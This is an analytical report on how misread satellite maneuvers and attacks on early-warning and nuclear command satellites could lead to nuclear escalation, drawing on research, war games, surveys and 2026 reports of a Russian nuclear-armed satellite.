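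In a conventional war between the United States and China in the western Pacific, China might fire conventional missiles at an American air base. An early-warning satellite would detect each launch and alert the base's missile defenses, which would give Chinese commanders an ordinary military reason to jam or blind the satellite. Tong Zhao and Li Bin, two Chinese scholars whose work SIPRI cites, have warned about attacks of this kind.

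The same satellite would also give the first warning of Chinese nuclear missiles heading for American cities. If China disabled it, officers in Washington would lose some of their nuclear warning over China, as they would expect to if China were preparing a nuclear strike. They could not tell why China had done it, and with less warning time they would be under more pressure to assume a nuclear strike was coming. This would be inadvertent escalation, because China would have meant to disable the satellite but not expected Washington to see a nuclear threat.

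James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has done much to develop this argument. He and his colleague Thomas MacDonald apply it to communications satellites in *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits*, published in Defense One in 2021 after Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile. Some American satellites carry orders to both conventional and nuclear forces. Russia might attack them to disrupt a conventional campaign, and Washington might respond by threatening to use nuclear weapons unless Russia backed off.

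There are good reasons to think leaders would be more careful than this. The owner of an entangled satellite knows that it supports conventional operations, so the owner can recognize that an attack on it might have a conventional purpose. The attacker also knows that the satellite has a nuclear role. SIPRI considers these satellites unlikely targets as long as the prospect of nuclear war deters leaders. Entanglement might even protect conventional forces, if an enemy leaves a satellite alone because of its nuclear role.

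*The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, a 2021 paper by Bahney and Péczeli from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, is less reassuring. They accept that the major powers have for decades used and threatened to use weapons that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads without nuclear escalation, but they see shared command systems as a greater danger than shared weapons. Early in a crisis, a limited or reversible cyberattack or jamming attack on these systems may look attractive because it kills nobody, the public probably won't notice, and it gives the attacker an advantage if fighting starts. All three countries' military doctrines call for attacks on command systems in a conventional war.

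No attack on an early-warning satellite is publicly known, so both sides of this debate rely on reasoning about how leaders would behave. The strongest part of Acton's argument is that an attacker's motive would be hard to establish in time. It is much less certain that leaders would then assume the worst.

Governments can reduce entanglement by paying for separate nuclear and conventional satellites. The United States is starting to divide its nuclear and conventional communications, and in 2025 it awarded Boeing a contract for new nuclear communications satellites. An enemy fighting a conventional war would have little reason to attack a satellite that carried only nuclear messages. But an attack on one would give its owner even more reason to fear a nuclear strike.

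### Close approaches in GEO

GEO offers these satellites some protection from missiles. According to SIPRI, no country is known to have an operational missile that can reach them, which leaves jamming, cyberattacks and co-orbital weapons as the main threats. But GEO makes them easier for another satellite to approach. Egeli notes that they share a single belt above the equator, with some only 75 km apart. A satellite could drift that far in a day by moving about 8 km above or below the belt. Starting and stopping the drift would take a total of about 0.6 m/s of delta-v, so one inspector satellite could visit many others in succession.

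A satellite's owner may not detect another satellite approaching early enough. Ground radars generally cannot track objects as far away as GEO, and telescopes need clear skies and cannot see part of the GEO belt for several hours a day because of the sun. When Egeli was writing, even the American tracking network might update the position of an object in a high orbit only once every three days, though operators watched their most valuable satellites more closely.

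Egeli imagines an early-warning or communications satellite that suddenly stops working during a crisis. The cause could be a fault, a tiny piece of debris, a cyberattack or a hidden attacker. In a second version, a foreign inspector satellite is nearby. The owner still has no direct evidence of an attack but is much more likely to suspect one.

The last DSP early-warning satellite, DSP 23, failed in peacetime in 2008 after a component broke, and the small satellites that later flew past it were American. If a Russian inspection satellite had been parked beside it when it failed, and the two countries had been close to war, American officials would have found it much harder to believe that a broken component was the cause.

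A satellite's approach could cause alarm even if nothing failed. Acton and MacDonald point out that operators sometimes move satellites along the belt to improve their performance, and that in a war such a move could look like the start of an attack on a nuclear command satellite. They therefore propose keep-out zones around these satellites.

Egeli thinks onboard autonomy would make an attacking satellite harder to detect, because it could exchange fewer signals with the ground. But its owner might find it harder to recall if the crisis eased during a slow approach. He also expects more autonomy to make accidents near sensitive satellites more likely. That is plausible for a satellite with wide freedom to maneuver, but good collision-avoidance software could also prevent accidents.

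Governments have so far tolerated many approaches to high-value satellites. Chinese researchers counted 14 close approaches by American satellites to Chinese ones in 2020 and 2021 alone, and none is known to have caused a nuclear alert. This is reassuring about peacetime, but the two countries were not at war during any of those approaches.

### What governments threaten to do

The United States has tried to deter attacks on its warning and command systems by suggesting that it might respond with nuclear weapons. The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review reserved this option for significant non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, including attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, and warning systems. Bahney and Péczeli understood American policy to cover satellites too.

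Acton and MacDonald urged the Biden administration to remove the threat. The administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review did not repeat the list, but it kept a role for nuclear weapons in deterring a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. A foreign government could not safely assume that blinding an early-warning satellite fell outside that range.

Russia's published policy is similar. The 2020 version allowed for nuclear use if an enemy attacked critical government or military sites and so disrupted Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The 2024 revision kept that condition. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but Egeli suggests that conventional attacks on its major strategic targets could still lead it to prepare its nuclear forces.

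A clear threat has some value because it lets an enemy know that attacking these satellites would be far more serious than attacking most others. It works less well against ambiguous acts. The 2018 list did not specify whether ten minutes of jamming, a dazzled sensor or an inspector 10 km away would count as an attack. A nuclear response to any of these would be so disproportionate that an enemy might doubt the threat and test it. The threat also cannot deter a fault or an accident, though it could make leaders feel they had to respond to one.

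### Do larger constellations remove the danger?

When the work is spread over hundreds of satellites, losing one reduces the constellation's capability only a little, as GAO notes. If one of six GEO satellites fails, one part of the world may be left with a gap in coverage until another satellite can cover it. A LEO satellite has any one place in view for only about 10 minutes at a time, so the gap it leaves keeps moving, and neighboring satellites can fill much of it.

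A large constellation should reduce the danger from misread maneuvers in particular. An inspection satellite beside one of 300 satellites threatens very little of the system, so the system's owner can wait to see what it does. An attacker would have to disable many satellites to open a lasting gap, which would be difficult to pass off as an accident.

The benefit of using many satellites depends on their failing separately. A cyberattack, a software error or a nuclear explosion in low Earth orbit could affect many at once, although the explosion would also damage other countries' satellites, including the attacker's own. Satellites in low orbits are also easier to attack, and American, Russian and Chinese missiles have all destroyed satellites there.

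SIPRI warns that countries may be more willing to attack a warning satellite in LEO than one in GEO. A single satellite would seem expendable, and the new constellation will have many conventional uses. Its data relays are meant to carry warnings of missile launches alongside other military communications. An enemy that attacked the relays to disrupt a conventional campaign could also weaken nuclear warning. The move to LEO could therefore increase entanglement even as it makes the system sturdier. Egeli fears that once countries start destroying satellites in LEO, they will be less reluctant to attack those in higher orbits.

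Commercial megaconstellations could also take on nuclear roles. Ayala Arboleda, citing a 2025 article by Acton, reports that there are no plans to use them for NC3, but Starlink could be modified to serve as a backup for nuclear communications. Its satellites use a different orbit and different systems from the existing ones, so an attack that worked against one network might not work against the other. SpaceX can also replace lost satellites quickly and cheaply. A more reliable backup would give leaders less reason to fear that an attack on their main satellites would cut them off from their forces.

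Using commercial satellites for nuclear communications would make those communications depend partly on a private owner. Elon Musk has reportedly cut off Ukrainian forces' access to Starlink more than once because he feared Russian nuclear retaliation. The government could require guaranteed service by contract, but an enemy might still try to frighten the company into withdrawing it.

Commercial satellites could also take on a smaller nuclear role by carrying government sensors. Ayala Arboleda suggests that the sensors could check whether missile defense interceptors had hit their targets. Outsiders might not know which satellites carried them and could suspect every satellite in the constellation of doing so.

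Russia has reportedly tried to jam Starlink in Ukraine, where the network supports conventional operations. If the United States made Starlink a backup for nuclear orders, the same jamming could interfere with American nuclear command. Unless Washington had announced the change, Russian commanders would have no reason to think their jamming could now have that effect.

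## How could a misread maneuver lead towards nuclear war?

No publicly known maneuver in orbit has brought two countries close to nuclear war, so any account of how one could is hypothetical. A good way to judge such an account is to break it into steps and ask how likely each one is. Suppose Country A sends an inspector satellite towards one of Country B's early-warning satellites without intending to attack it. Six things would have to happen for the approach to end in nuclear war.

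| Link | What happens |
|---|---|
| Judgment | B's officers or software conclude that the approach is hostile |
| Response | B's commanders order a response, or an automatic defense triggers one |
| Damage | A satellite stops working |
| Lost warning | B detects missile launches later than before, or misses some |
| Interpretation | B's leaders take the loss as preparation for a nuclear strike |
| Nuclear use | One side uses nuclear weapons |

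*Escalation Risks at the Space–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI paper by Raju and Wan (2024), gives an uncoordinated approach to a rival's early-warning satellite as an example of how inadvertent escalation might begin. It does not estimate how likely this is.

### From an approach to a disabled satellite

B's officers might well judge the approach hostile. *Parameters to Assess Escalation Risks in Space* (Raju, 2025) says that a country may see an unexplained approach to one of its nuclear command satellites as a threat to its whole nuclear command system. American officials called Kosmos 2612's approach to ICEYE-X36 threatening, even though ICEYE-X36 is only a commercial satellite.

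Mutual suspicion makes each country more likely to judge a maneuver hostile. *U.S. Intel Warns China's Space-Based Directed Energy Weapons Could Soon Threaten Satellites* (Altman, 2026) reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency warned in October 2026 that China could use directed-energy weapons in orbit against satellites by the end of the decade. *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese military commentator who compared Washington to a thief shouting "stop the thief".

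B's officers would also know that many foreign satellites have come close, taken pictures and left. An announcement from A beforehand might reassure them. Autonomy could make a misreading more or less likely. Good tracking software might show that the inspector was only drifting past, but software that scores intent could produce many false alarms. If A's inspector chose its own burns, A's controllers might be unable to explain the latest one when B asked.

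Countries have so far responded mildly to unwelcome approaches. Two Chinese satellites moved away from an American inspection satellite in 2022, and the United States protested about Kosmos 2612 only after it had left. But Raju and Wan see signs that the United States is preparing to respond quickly to threats in space. They also cite Chinese writings in which "proactive defence" in space can include striking before an expected attack.

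Autonomy probably matters most at this point. A commander can wait for more information, whereas an automatic defense acts as soon as its conditions are met. If B allowed its software only to close shutters or move satellites away, the chain would probably stop here.

It could also stop if B's defense succeeded, because B would have disabled A's inspector and its own warning satellite would still be working. B could still lose warning if the inspector or a bodyguard collided with the warning satellite, if A retaliated against it, or if debris from B's own shot hit it. Suppose the shot breaks the inspector into 1,000 fragments flying evenly in all directions, and the warning satellite presents an area of 50 square meters to them. If the inspector is 1 km away, the chance that at least one fragment hits the warning satellite is about 0.4 percent. At 100 m, it is about one in three. A careful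 commander would therefore avoid firing at a nearby intruder.

No country has physically destroyed another's satellite, according to Raju. But satellites break down by themselves, and a breakdown during a tense approach could have the same effect as an attack. Raju and Wan note that operators used to blame failures on natural causes such as radiation, but experts now think operators might suspect an attack even in peacetime. Autonomy could make damage more likely by speeding up an encounter, or less likely by moving the satellite out of danger in time.

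### When two automated defenses meet

If both countries used automated defenses, a response could quickly lead to damage. Suppose B keeps a bodyguard satellite near its warning satellite, and A sends an escort with its inspector. Each country programs its guard to respond to a move towards it by halving the distance between the two guards, and to start jamming at 1 km.

In a hypothetical encounter, guard satellites from countries A and B start 16 km apart. B's guard closes the distance to 8 km because an inspector satellite is approaching. A's guard responds by closing to 4 km, B's closes to 2 km and A's closes to 1 km, and then both start jamming. If each move takes ten minutes, the guards reach this point in 40 minutes without anyone in either country having decided to attack.

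Whether such an exchange dies down or grows depends on how strongly each side reacts. If both guards answer every move with one 0.8 times as large, the moves shrink to about a tenth of their original size after ten responses. But if A's guard answers with moves 1.5 times as large while B's stays at 0.8, each pair of responses multiplies the size by 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, and the exchange grows. B's engineers cannot prevent this just by making their own guard react mildly, because they don't control how A's reacts.

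People can get into the same spiral, but they move more slowly and may notice what is happening. A guard that had to wait for a person's approval after one response would also break the spiral. Running out of propellant would eventually end it too, though perhaps not before the jamming started.

There is no publicly known case of two automated defenses reacting to each other in orbit.

### From lost warning to nuclear use

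Losing one satellite would reduce B's warning without ending it. How much warning B lost would depend on which satellite failed and how well other satellites and radars could cover the gap. Autonomy has little direct effect on the size of this loss.

B's leaders would then have to decide what the loss meant. In 2023 the United States told a UN working group that countries could view interference with missile-warning satellites "as a precursor to other, more escalatory activities". Russia's military doctrine lists disruption of its missile-warning systems as a military threat, a term it uses for situations with a real possibility of armed conflict. Raju and Wan think a country would probably interpret an attack on its early-warning system as preparation for a nuclear first strike. Its leaders might then feel they had to use their nuclear weapons or lose them.

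Losing the satellite should alarm B's leaders less if satellites are often lost for other reasons. Suppose they initially think there is a 1 percent chance that a nuclear strike is imminent, and that A would disable this satellite before 90 percent of such strikes. If they also expect a 30 percent chance of losing it in a conventional war, the loss should raise their estimate to about 3 percent, which would still frighten any leader. If they expect only a 1 percent chance of losing it for any other reason, the estimate should rise to about 48 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why attacks on satellites in a conventional war would make each loss weaker evidence of a nuclear strike.

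Autonomy could make the worst interpretation more likely. Raju and Wan warn that AI may shorten the time leaders have to respond, and that people may accept its output without checking it against other evidence. Also, if A's satellite acted without an order, A's leaders could truthfully tell B that they had not ordered an attack, but B would have little reason to believe them.

The closest real test came in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian early-warning radars. According to Raju, American officials were worried enough to caution Ukraine. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, which is good evidence that a country can lose some early-warning coverage without assuming that a nuclear strike is coming. But Russia had little reason to expect one from Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, and it might have interpreted an American attack on the same radars very differently.

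Even if B's leaders suspected a nuclear strike was coming, they would have a strong reason to wait. A country that launches on warning does so because its sensors have detected missiles, and the loss of a satellite's signal is not such a detection. Russia's nuclear policy, for instance, allows a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies. To launch, B's leaders would have to act without such data or receive a false alarm from another sensor. A false alarm like the one in 1983 would be far more dangerous just after the loss of a satellite.

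Autonomy should have little direct effect on nuclear use, because the United States, Russia and China all reject fully automating nuclear decisions. Software could still affect those decisions by shaping what leaders see and how much time they think they have.

### Why the chances could rise together

The chance of the whole chain is the product of the chances of its six links, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have already happened. Nobody knows the real values. If each link had a 10 percent chance, the chance of the whole chain would be one in a million. If each had a 50 percent chance, it would be about 1.6 percent, more than 15,000 times as high.

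The real chances would also differ between links. Nuclear use is probably much less likely than the other five links, even in a crisis. If it had a 1 percent chance and the others had 50 percent each, the whole chain would have about a 1 in 3,200 chance.

A crisis could raise all six chances at once. In a war over Taiwan, for example, officers would expect attacks on their satellites, and commanders might already have permission to respond. Weapons would be ready, and earlier fighting might have damaged other warning sensors. Leaders would be worried about nuclear attack before the satellite failed.

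This makes averages misleading. Suppose that 99 of every 100 approaches to warning satellites happen in calm times, when each link has a 10 percent chance, and one happens in a crisis, when each has a 50 percent chance. The average chance of nuclear war is then about 1 in 6,400 per approach, and the crisis approach accounts for more than 99 percent of that risk. If an analyst instead averaged the chance for each link first, which gives 10.4 percent, and then multiplied those averages, the result would be about 1 in 790,000, understating the risk more than a hundredfold.

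Halving the chance of any one link halves the chance of the whole chain, so governments can start with whichever link is cheapest to weaken. For example, announcing an approach beforehand costs much less than building another set of warning satellites. But an announcement would not help if a warning satellite failed during a crisis with no other satellite near it.

### How serious would an act in orbit appear?

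Governments have no shared way to judge how escalatory an act in space is. Raju proposes four parameters: the target, the capability used, the effect and the wider consequences.

| Parameter | Less likely to escalate | More likely to escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A satellite with little military value | A missile-warning or nuclear communications satellite |
| Capability | Jamming or dazzling | A deliberate collision or a nuclear explosion |
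| Effect | A brief interruption | Permanent loss of the satellite |
| Consequences | Minor inconvenience for civilians | Deaths, widespread power cuts or long-lasting debris |

Jamming is usually reversible, but it can still do serious harm. Jamming navigation signals, for example, could send an aircraft fatally off course. The victim may also not know that the interference is temporary. If jamming interrupts a military satellite's communications during a battle, commanders may have to plan as though they had lost the satellite for good.

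The parameters help explain why the same maneuver could cause very different reactions. Kosmos 2612 flew beside a commercial satellite, used no known weapon and caused no known damage. The same maneuver beside an American early-warning satellite would have been much more alarming.

Raju does not weight the parameters or combine them into a score, and says that the likelihood of escalation also depends on who is involved and whether they are already in a crisis. Some of the necessary information would also be missing at first. When a satellite suddenly stops working, its owner immediately knows what the target was, if there was an attack, but could take hours or days to find out whether anyone used a weapon and whether the satellite will recover. Early judgments would therefore depend heavily on the target, which is another reason to worry about unexplained maneuvers near warning satellites.

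### Satellite attacks in Russian thinking about nuclear war

*Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026) argues that Soviet planners saw the destruction of American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war, and that Russian planners still do. During the Cold War, Soviet targets included the few American early-warning satellites. One Soviet weapon, Istrebitel Sputnik, in service from 1978 to 1993, was itself a satellite. It approached its target using preprogrammed maneuvers and commands from the ground, then tracked the target with its own radar.

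If Stein is right, American officers who lost a warning satellite during a crisis with Russia would have good reason to fear a nuclear strike. But the loss would not prove that one was coming, because the Soviet Union also planned to attack satellites to disrupt conventional operations.

Stein's account of current Russian thinking draws on articles in *Military Thought*, a journal affiliated with Russia's defense ministry. The articles show what Russian military writers are discussing, but they are not war plans. Much of the discussion concerns commercial networks that help Ukraine, such as Starlink. The writers suggest blinding satellites' cameras with lasers, destroying satellites or ground stations, and placing jamming satellites in Starlink's orbits. Russia could do all of this in a conventional war.

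One article argues that space combat requires more precision than human pilots can achieve. It predicts that combat spacecraft will be highly or even fully automatic, with people able to intervene. This is a theory about future tactics and does not show that Russia has such spacecraft. But if Russia and a rival both built them, their automated defenses would be much more likely to encounter each other.

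Stein also thinks that American plans for missile interceptors in orbit give Russia more reason to want a nuclear weapon there. Shooting down hundreds or thousands of satellites one at a time would be difficult, but a nuclear explosion could disable many at once. The explosion would damage Russian satellites too, so Russia would probably have to value the American losses more than its own.

### Reports of a Russian nuclear-armed satellite

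On November 23, 2026, the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Western intelligence services believed Russia planned to launch a satellite with a nuclear weapon by the end of the year. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, examined the reports and their sources. According to the reports, the satellite, called Sputnik-S, is fully built and has been in storage near Moscow for several years. Intelligence services warned in early November that Russia could launch it within 60 days and that it would be ready for use soon afterwards.

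These claims go beyond what the American government has published. The DIA assessed in 2024 that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, according to FPRI's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026). David (2026) reports in *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* that the agency still described the weapon as under development in its October 2026 assessment and warned that such a weapon could suddenly disable or degrade thousands of satellites.

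| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Russia is developing a nuclear-armed satellite | Published American intelligence assessments |
| Sputnik-S is complete and in storage near Moscow | German media reports based on unnamed Western sources |
| Russia plans to launch it by the end of 2026 | The same reports, with unclear confidence |
| Russia has put a nuclear weapon in orbit | None |

Lewis could not tell how confident the intelligence services were, because the German stories do not preserve the wording of the original warnings. They variously report that Western services "assume" Russia intends to launch the satellite, that it "apparently plans" to, and that it "could", which would not mean it had decided to.

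According to *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026), the German military's Space Command and the foreign intelligence service would neither confirm nor deny the reports, though a government spokesman said Berlin took them "very seriously". In June, the head of Space Command, Major General Michael Traut, had spoken only of a "suspicion" that Russia might be working on the technology.

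The Kremlin dismissed the reports, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch* (2026). The Russian state news site Vesti quotes its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, as saying that officials had not seen them. He added that they contained too many vague and unattributed claims to take seriously. The Kremlin would have reason to deny a real program, but the complaint about vagueness has some basis, since Lewis also had difficulty with the wording. No launch had come to light by early December 2026.

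A related satellite, Kosmos 2553, is already in orbit. FPRI describes it as a satellite meant to test the effects of radiation, and Sputnik-S as its suspected operational version. Stein's more detailed description of Kosmos 2553 is that it may have been testing electronics, though at one point he writes of a Russian decision to "test a nuclear armed satellite in orbit", which could give the impression that it carried a nuclear weapon. He also calls it Cosmos-2558, apparently by mistake, since Cosmos-2558 is the satellite Russia launched into the orbital plane of USA 326 in 2022.

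Russia could use Sputnik-S to deliberately set off a nuclear explosion in orbit, but launching the satellite could also make misread maneuvers more likely. The United States would want to inspect it closely, and Russian officers might see an American approach as an attempt to disable part of their nuclear forces. If Russia launched it under the usual Kosmos name, American officers might also suspect the wrong satellite. *Countering Russian escalation in space* (Klein and Starling Daniels, 2026) reports that General Chance Saltzman, while head of the Space Force, called the possible launch date "Day Zero" because from then on nobody could count on being able to use space the next day.

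### Reasons for doubt

Most approaches take at least a day, so a government that uses the time well has little need to respond hastily. But rival governments may not talk to each other in that time, and an inspector satellite already a kilometer from its target can reach it in minutes.

Backup sensors are another good reason to doubt that a misread maneuver would lead to nuclear war. A country planning a nuclear first strike would want to disable as much of its enemy's warning system as possible, so disabling only one satellite would be an odd way to begin. B's leaders could check whether their other satellites and radars were still working. But they might still fear that more losses would soon follow, especially if A had inspector satellites near several of theirs.

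The final step, a nuclear launch, is especially doubtful because humans control it. A president can decide to wait even when an automatic defense has not, and in 1983 Stanislav Petrov showed that an officer can distrust an alarm. But the decision would still depend on what sensors and software had reported, and automatic systems might already have damaged a satellite before a president had to decide. Human control therefore protects better against a nuclear launch than against the events that might lead to one.

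Raju and Wan acknowledge that the danger of nuclear war should discourage countries from attacking warning satellites or behaving recklessly near them. But governments deliberately leave their red lines vague, so a rival could cross one without knowing it.

So far, countries have jammed satellite signals, hacked satellite networks and flown close to one another's satellites without going to war over it. In February 2022, a cyberattack that several governments blamed on Russia disrupted the Viasat network, affecting Ukraine's military and civilians across Europe. Ukraine was already under invasion, but no other affected country is known to have responded with force. This is strong evidence that interference in space does not automatically lead to escalation.

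The record can't rule out a small risk, though. Even 100 approaches without escalation would be consistent with a risk of up to about 3 percent per approach. Most known approaches were also between countries that were not fighting each other at the time. The war in Ukraine is some evidence of wartime restraint, since Russia has threatened commercial satellites without destroying any, but the United States is not fighting Russia directly.

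Klein and Starling Daniels believe Russia might attack satellites before or during a war to make the United States back down. They argue that Western analysts underestimate this danger by assuming that Russian leaders think as Western analysts do. Such an attack would be deliberate escalation, but an American officer who expected one would be more likely to mistake a satellite inspection for an attack. Their report recommends stronger American defenses. Its prediction relies largely on Russian doctrine because Russia has never destroyed another country's satellite.

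Governments' restraint in peacetime is a reasonable guide to how they will react to the next few satellite inspections, but a much poorer guide to how they would react during a major war between nuclear powers. The United States, Russia and China have never fought such a war against one another in the satellite age. If they did, each side would have military reasons to attack satellites that also provide nuclear warning, so an officer who saw a foreign satellite approaching one of these would have much better grounds for expecting an attack than in peacetime.

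## What do war games and models show about escalation in space?

Because no misread maneuver has yet led to fighting, researchers study escalation in space by putting people in invented crises, surveying the public and building models. They have published only a few such studies, nearly all American. No known study has run the same incident with and without autonomy, so there is even less evidence about autonomy than about escalation in general.

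### An ambiguous collision

The game whose scenario most resembled a misread maneuver took place in June 2024. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington nonprofit, ran it, and SpaceNews published an account of it. Current and retired officials, congressional staff and outside experts played Taiwan, the satellite company Eutelsat OneWeb and a group of spacefaring countries that included the United States. The organizers played China.

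Early in the game, a OneWeb satellite tried and failed to avoid a Chinese one, and Beijing filed a legal complaint. The OneWeb team gathered data to show its satellite was not to blame, while Taiwan's team asked for an investigation. Chinese debris-removal satellites later damaged American military satellites, and China cut Taiwan's undersea cables and blockaded some of its ports. Most of the allied team still wanted proof of hostile intent before using force. The American players attacked BeiDou, China's navigation system, only after China had damaged three of their satellites. The account describes this in one place as covert hacking of BeiDou's ground stations and in another as blinding its satellites with lasers. When the game ended, further escalation seemed likely.

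The players' hesitation is some evidence that governments would not immediately retaliate for a suspicious collision. But the players hesitated partly because they knew little about American weapons that can temporarily disable a satellite, most of which are highly classified. Some thought afterwards that they should have acted sooner, and officers who knew the weapons better might act sooner.

### How players ranked different attacks

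The Mitchell Institute, a think tank that promotes American air and space power, held a two-day Conflict in Space workshop in January 2026. *Space Superiority Through the Spectrum of Conflict* (Galbreath, Reeves and Pumroy, 2026) reports that the participants included 25 people from government and the military, 21 from industry and six foreign officers. They formed four teams, each representing an American regional command.

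The organizers presented five rounds of incidents spread over 180 imaginary days. They asked the teams how serious each incident was and what the United States could do about it. All the teams got the same incidents in the first and last rounds and different ones in between.

| Day | Examples of incidents | Players' judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A commercial satellite fails as two Chinese satellites approach, and one of them tows it away on live video | More serious than the existing rivalry |
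| 45 | Jamming, dazzling and cyberattacks | Much more serious if adversaries were working together |
| 60 | Debris from a Chinese missile test kills an American astronaut; Russian jamming causes two airliners to collide | On the brink of conflict, but not an automatic trigger for a military response |
| 90 | China invades Taiwan and attacks American satellites | The invasion crosses a clear red line |
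| 180 | An unidentified country sets off a nuclear weapon in LEO | A further escalation if they knew who did it, but less escalatory than physical attacks on the United States |

Slides by Galbreath and colleagues report that the players clearly distinguished losing commercial, military and national satellites from losing the NC3 systems that direct nuclear forces. This supports the idea that the target strongly affects how people judge an attack. The slides do not show how the players would have responded to the loss of an NC3 satellite.

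The workshop provides less evidence about early-warning satellites. China attacked some of them in GEO on day 90, but it was also invading Taiwan, jamming signals across the western Pacific and firing lasers at satellites in LEO. The players would have considered this a war even if China had left the warning satellites alone. A reversible attack on warning satellites in GEO on day 60, before the invasion, would have been a much better test. The slides list one as an alternative incident, but the final scenario leaves it out.

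The order of events may also have affected how players judged the nuclear explosion. By day 180, one team had already dealt with missile strikes on bases in the United States. Players who faced the explosion on the first day might have found it more shocking.

No team played China or Russia, and the attacks followed a script regardless of what the players proposed. The workshop therefore shows how people judged incidents, but not whether a response would have calmed or provoked a rival. The published findings don't specify when players chose to attack satellites, although players wanted the United States to be able to "respond in kind".

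The findings also don't cover which decisions the players would have delegated to junior officers or software. Galbreath and colleagues do want clearer rules so that leaders can respond quickly and spend less time analyzing what an adversary has done. That would be risky in a case like the first incident, where nobody knew why the commercial satellite had failed. They also recommend building constellations that can absorb an attack, which seems safer because it would give leaders more time.

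The institute had an interest in the result. It is affiliated with the Air & Space Forces Association, whose magazine covered the workshop in *New Report Looks at US Options for Potential Escalating Conflict in Space*. Galbreath told reporters the main lesson was that the Space Force needs sustained growth. The institute also chose the incidents and wrote the summary, though this does not invalidate what the players said.

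### Faster escalation in the Schriever games

The US military's Schriever war games are larger and mostly secret. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hard Lessons at the Schriever Wargame* (2011) describes the 2010 game, which Air Force Space Command ran over four days with about 600 participants. In the scenario, set in 2022, a rival resembling China disabled the space and computer systems of an American ally. When the United States came to the ally's aid, the rival attacked American systems too, and kept attacking despite American efforts to deter it.

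The game escalated much faster than the 2024 game, probably because of how the organizers set up the two sides. A small group made the rival's decisions and had certain trigger points in mind from the start, while the American side had to work through something like Washington's real bureaucracy. Colonel Roger Vincent, whose center ran the game, acknowledged this difference. The result shows how a slow government might struggle against a determined attacker, but it is not evidence that China would behave like that attacker.

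Some officials came away wanting to settle more decisions in advance. Joseph Rouge, then director of the National Security Space Office, called for rules of engagement for field commanders and an "automatic response" to follow any decision to escalate. He seems to have meant a response planned beforehand, since he did not propose that software order it.

Later games also covered escalation. The 2019 Schriever game had more than 350 participants and aimed to explore ways to control escalation, according to SatNews (2019). US Space Command began a classified series called Apollo Insight in 2026. Ars Technica's *A new US military wargame series began by simulating a nuclear weapon* (2026) reports that the first game involved a potential nuclear detonation in orbit. Players in classified games can discuss real weapons, but outsiders learn only what officials choose to release.

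### Proof and red lines

Players in all three games had trouble working out who had done what and why. Lieutenant General Larry James, who took part in the 2010 game, said at a later conference that an object might have been in orbit for years without anyone knowing what it was for. In the Mitchell workshop, lack of information was one of the main obstacles to choosing a response.

The games produced conflicting advice about red lines. After the 2010 game, Vincent argued that red lines can't deter an adversary that doesn't know about them. The Mitchell participants saw the value of clearer rules but worried that precise red lines would encourage rivals to do anything just short of crossing them. Both concerns are reasonable, and a government could reduce the conflict between them by setting precise red lines for a few satellites, such as those that warn of nuclear attack, and vaguer ones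 for the rest.

After the 2024 game, its organizers recommended that the United States develop more weapons whose use it could plausibly deny. This is odd, because players in the game struggled to tell accidents from attacks. Such weapons would give American leaders more options, but they would leave Chinese leaders just as unsure whether they had been attacked.

The findings from all these games are fragile because the organizers ran each scenario only once. All four Mitchell teams considered the first incident an escalation, but even if the teams had been a random sample, that result would be consistent with only about 47 percent of similar teams agreeing. Players also know that nobody will die if they make a mistake, which might make them more willing to attack than a real commander, or less frightened by the loss of a warning satellite.

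### What the public would support

Surveys can reach more people than games can, though the best-known one about attacks on satellites was small. In 2023, researchers at the University of North Dakota asked 173 people about several hypothetical attacks. New Space Economy, a website that summarized the paper, gives these results:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is destroying enough GPS satellites to disable the system an act of war? | 53% said "definitely" |
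| Should the United States destroy at least one foreign satellite if an adversary destroys an American intelligence satellite? | 59% said yes |
| Should it attack a foreign satellite first if an attack on an American one seems imminent? | 44% said "probably" or "definitely"; 31% were unsure |
| How much should avoiding debris matter when choosing a response? | 65% said "a lot" or "a great deal" |

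Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the first result might not reflect a majority of the public. Support for retaliation seems higher than in the 2024 game, where players waited until China had damaged three satellites. But the survey question specified that an adversary had destroyed the satellite, while the players had to work out whether the damage was deliberate.

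The survey does not show whether people treat an attack on a satellite like an attack on Earth. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign people to read about one or the other, while keeping the damage, the attacker and the certainty of blame the same. No published experiment is known to have done this.

In a similar experiment, described in *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin compared cyberattacks with physical attacks, varying their effects and how certainly and how soon the victim could identify the attacker. They argue that covertness affects support for retaliation more than the type of attack or the damage does. If this also applies in orbit, doubt about who disabled a satellite might affect support for retaliation more than whether the attacker used a jammer or a projectile.

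Public opinion can influence the leaders who command satellites. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a survey study of automated nuclear systems, cites experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favored it. Public opinion could therefore affect a decision to retaliate made after several days, but it would have little influence on an officer who had two minutes to respond to an approaching spacecraft.

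### What the models assume

The most relevant model comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Space* (Hayden, Abel et al., 2020) uses system dynamics, a method for studying how causes and effects feed back on one another. It diagrams these links but does not simulate them.

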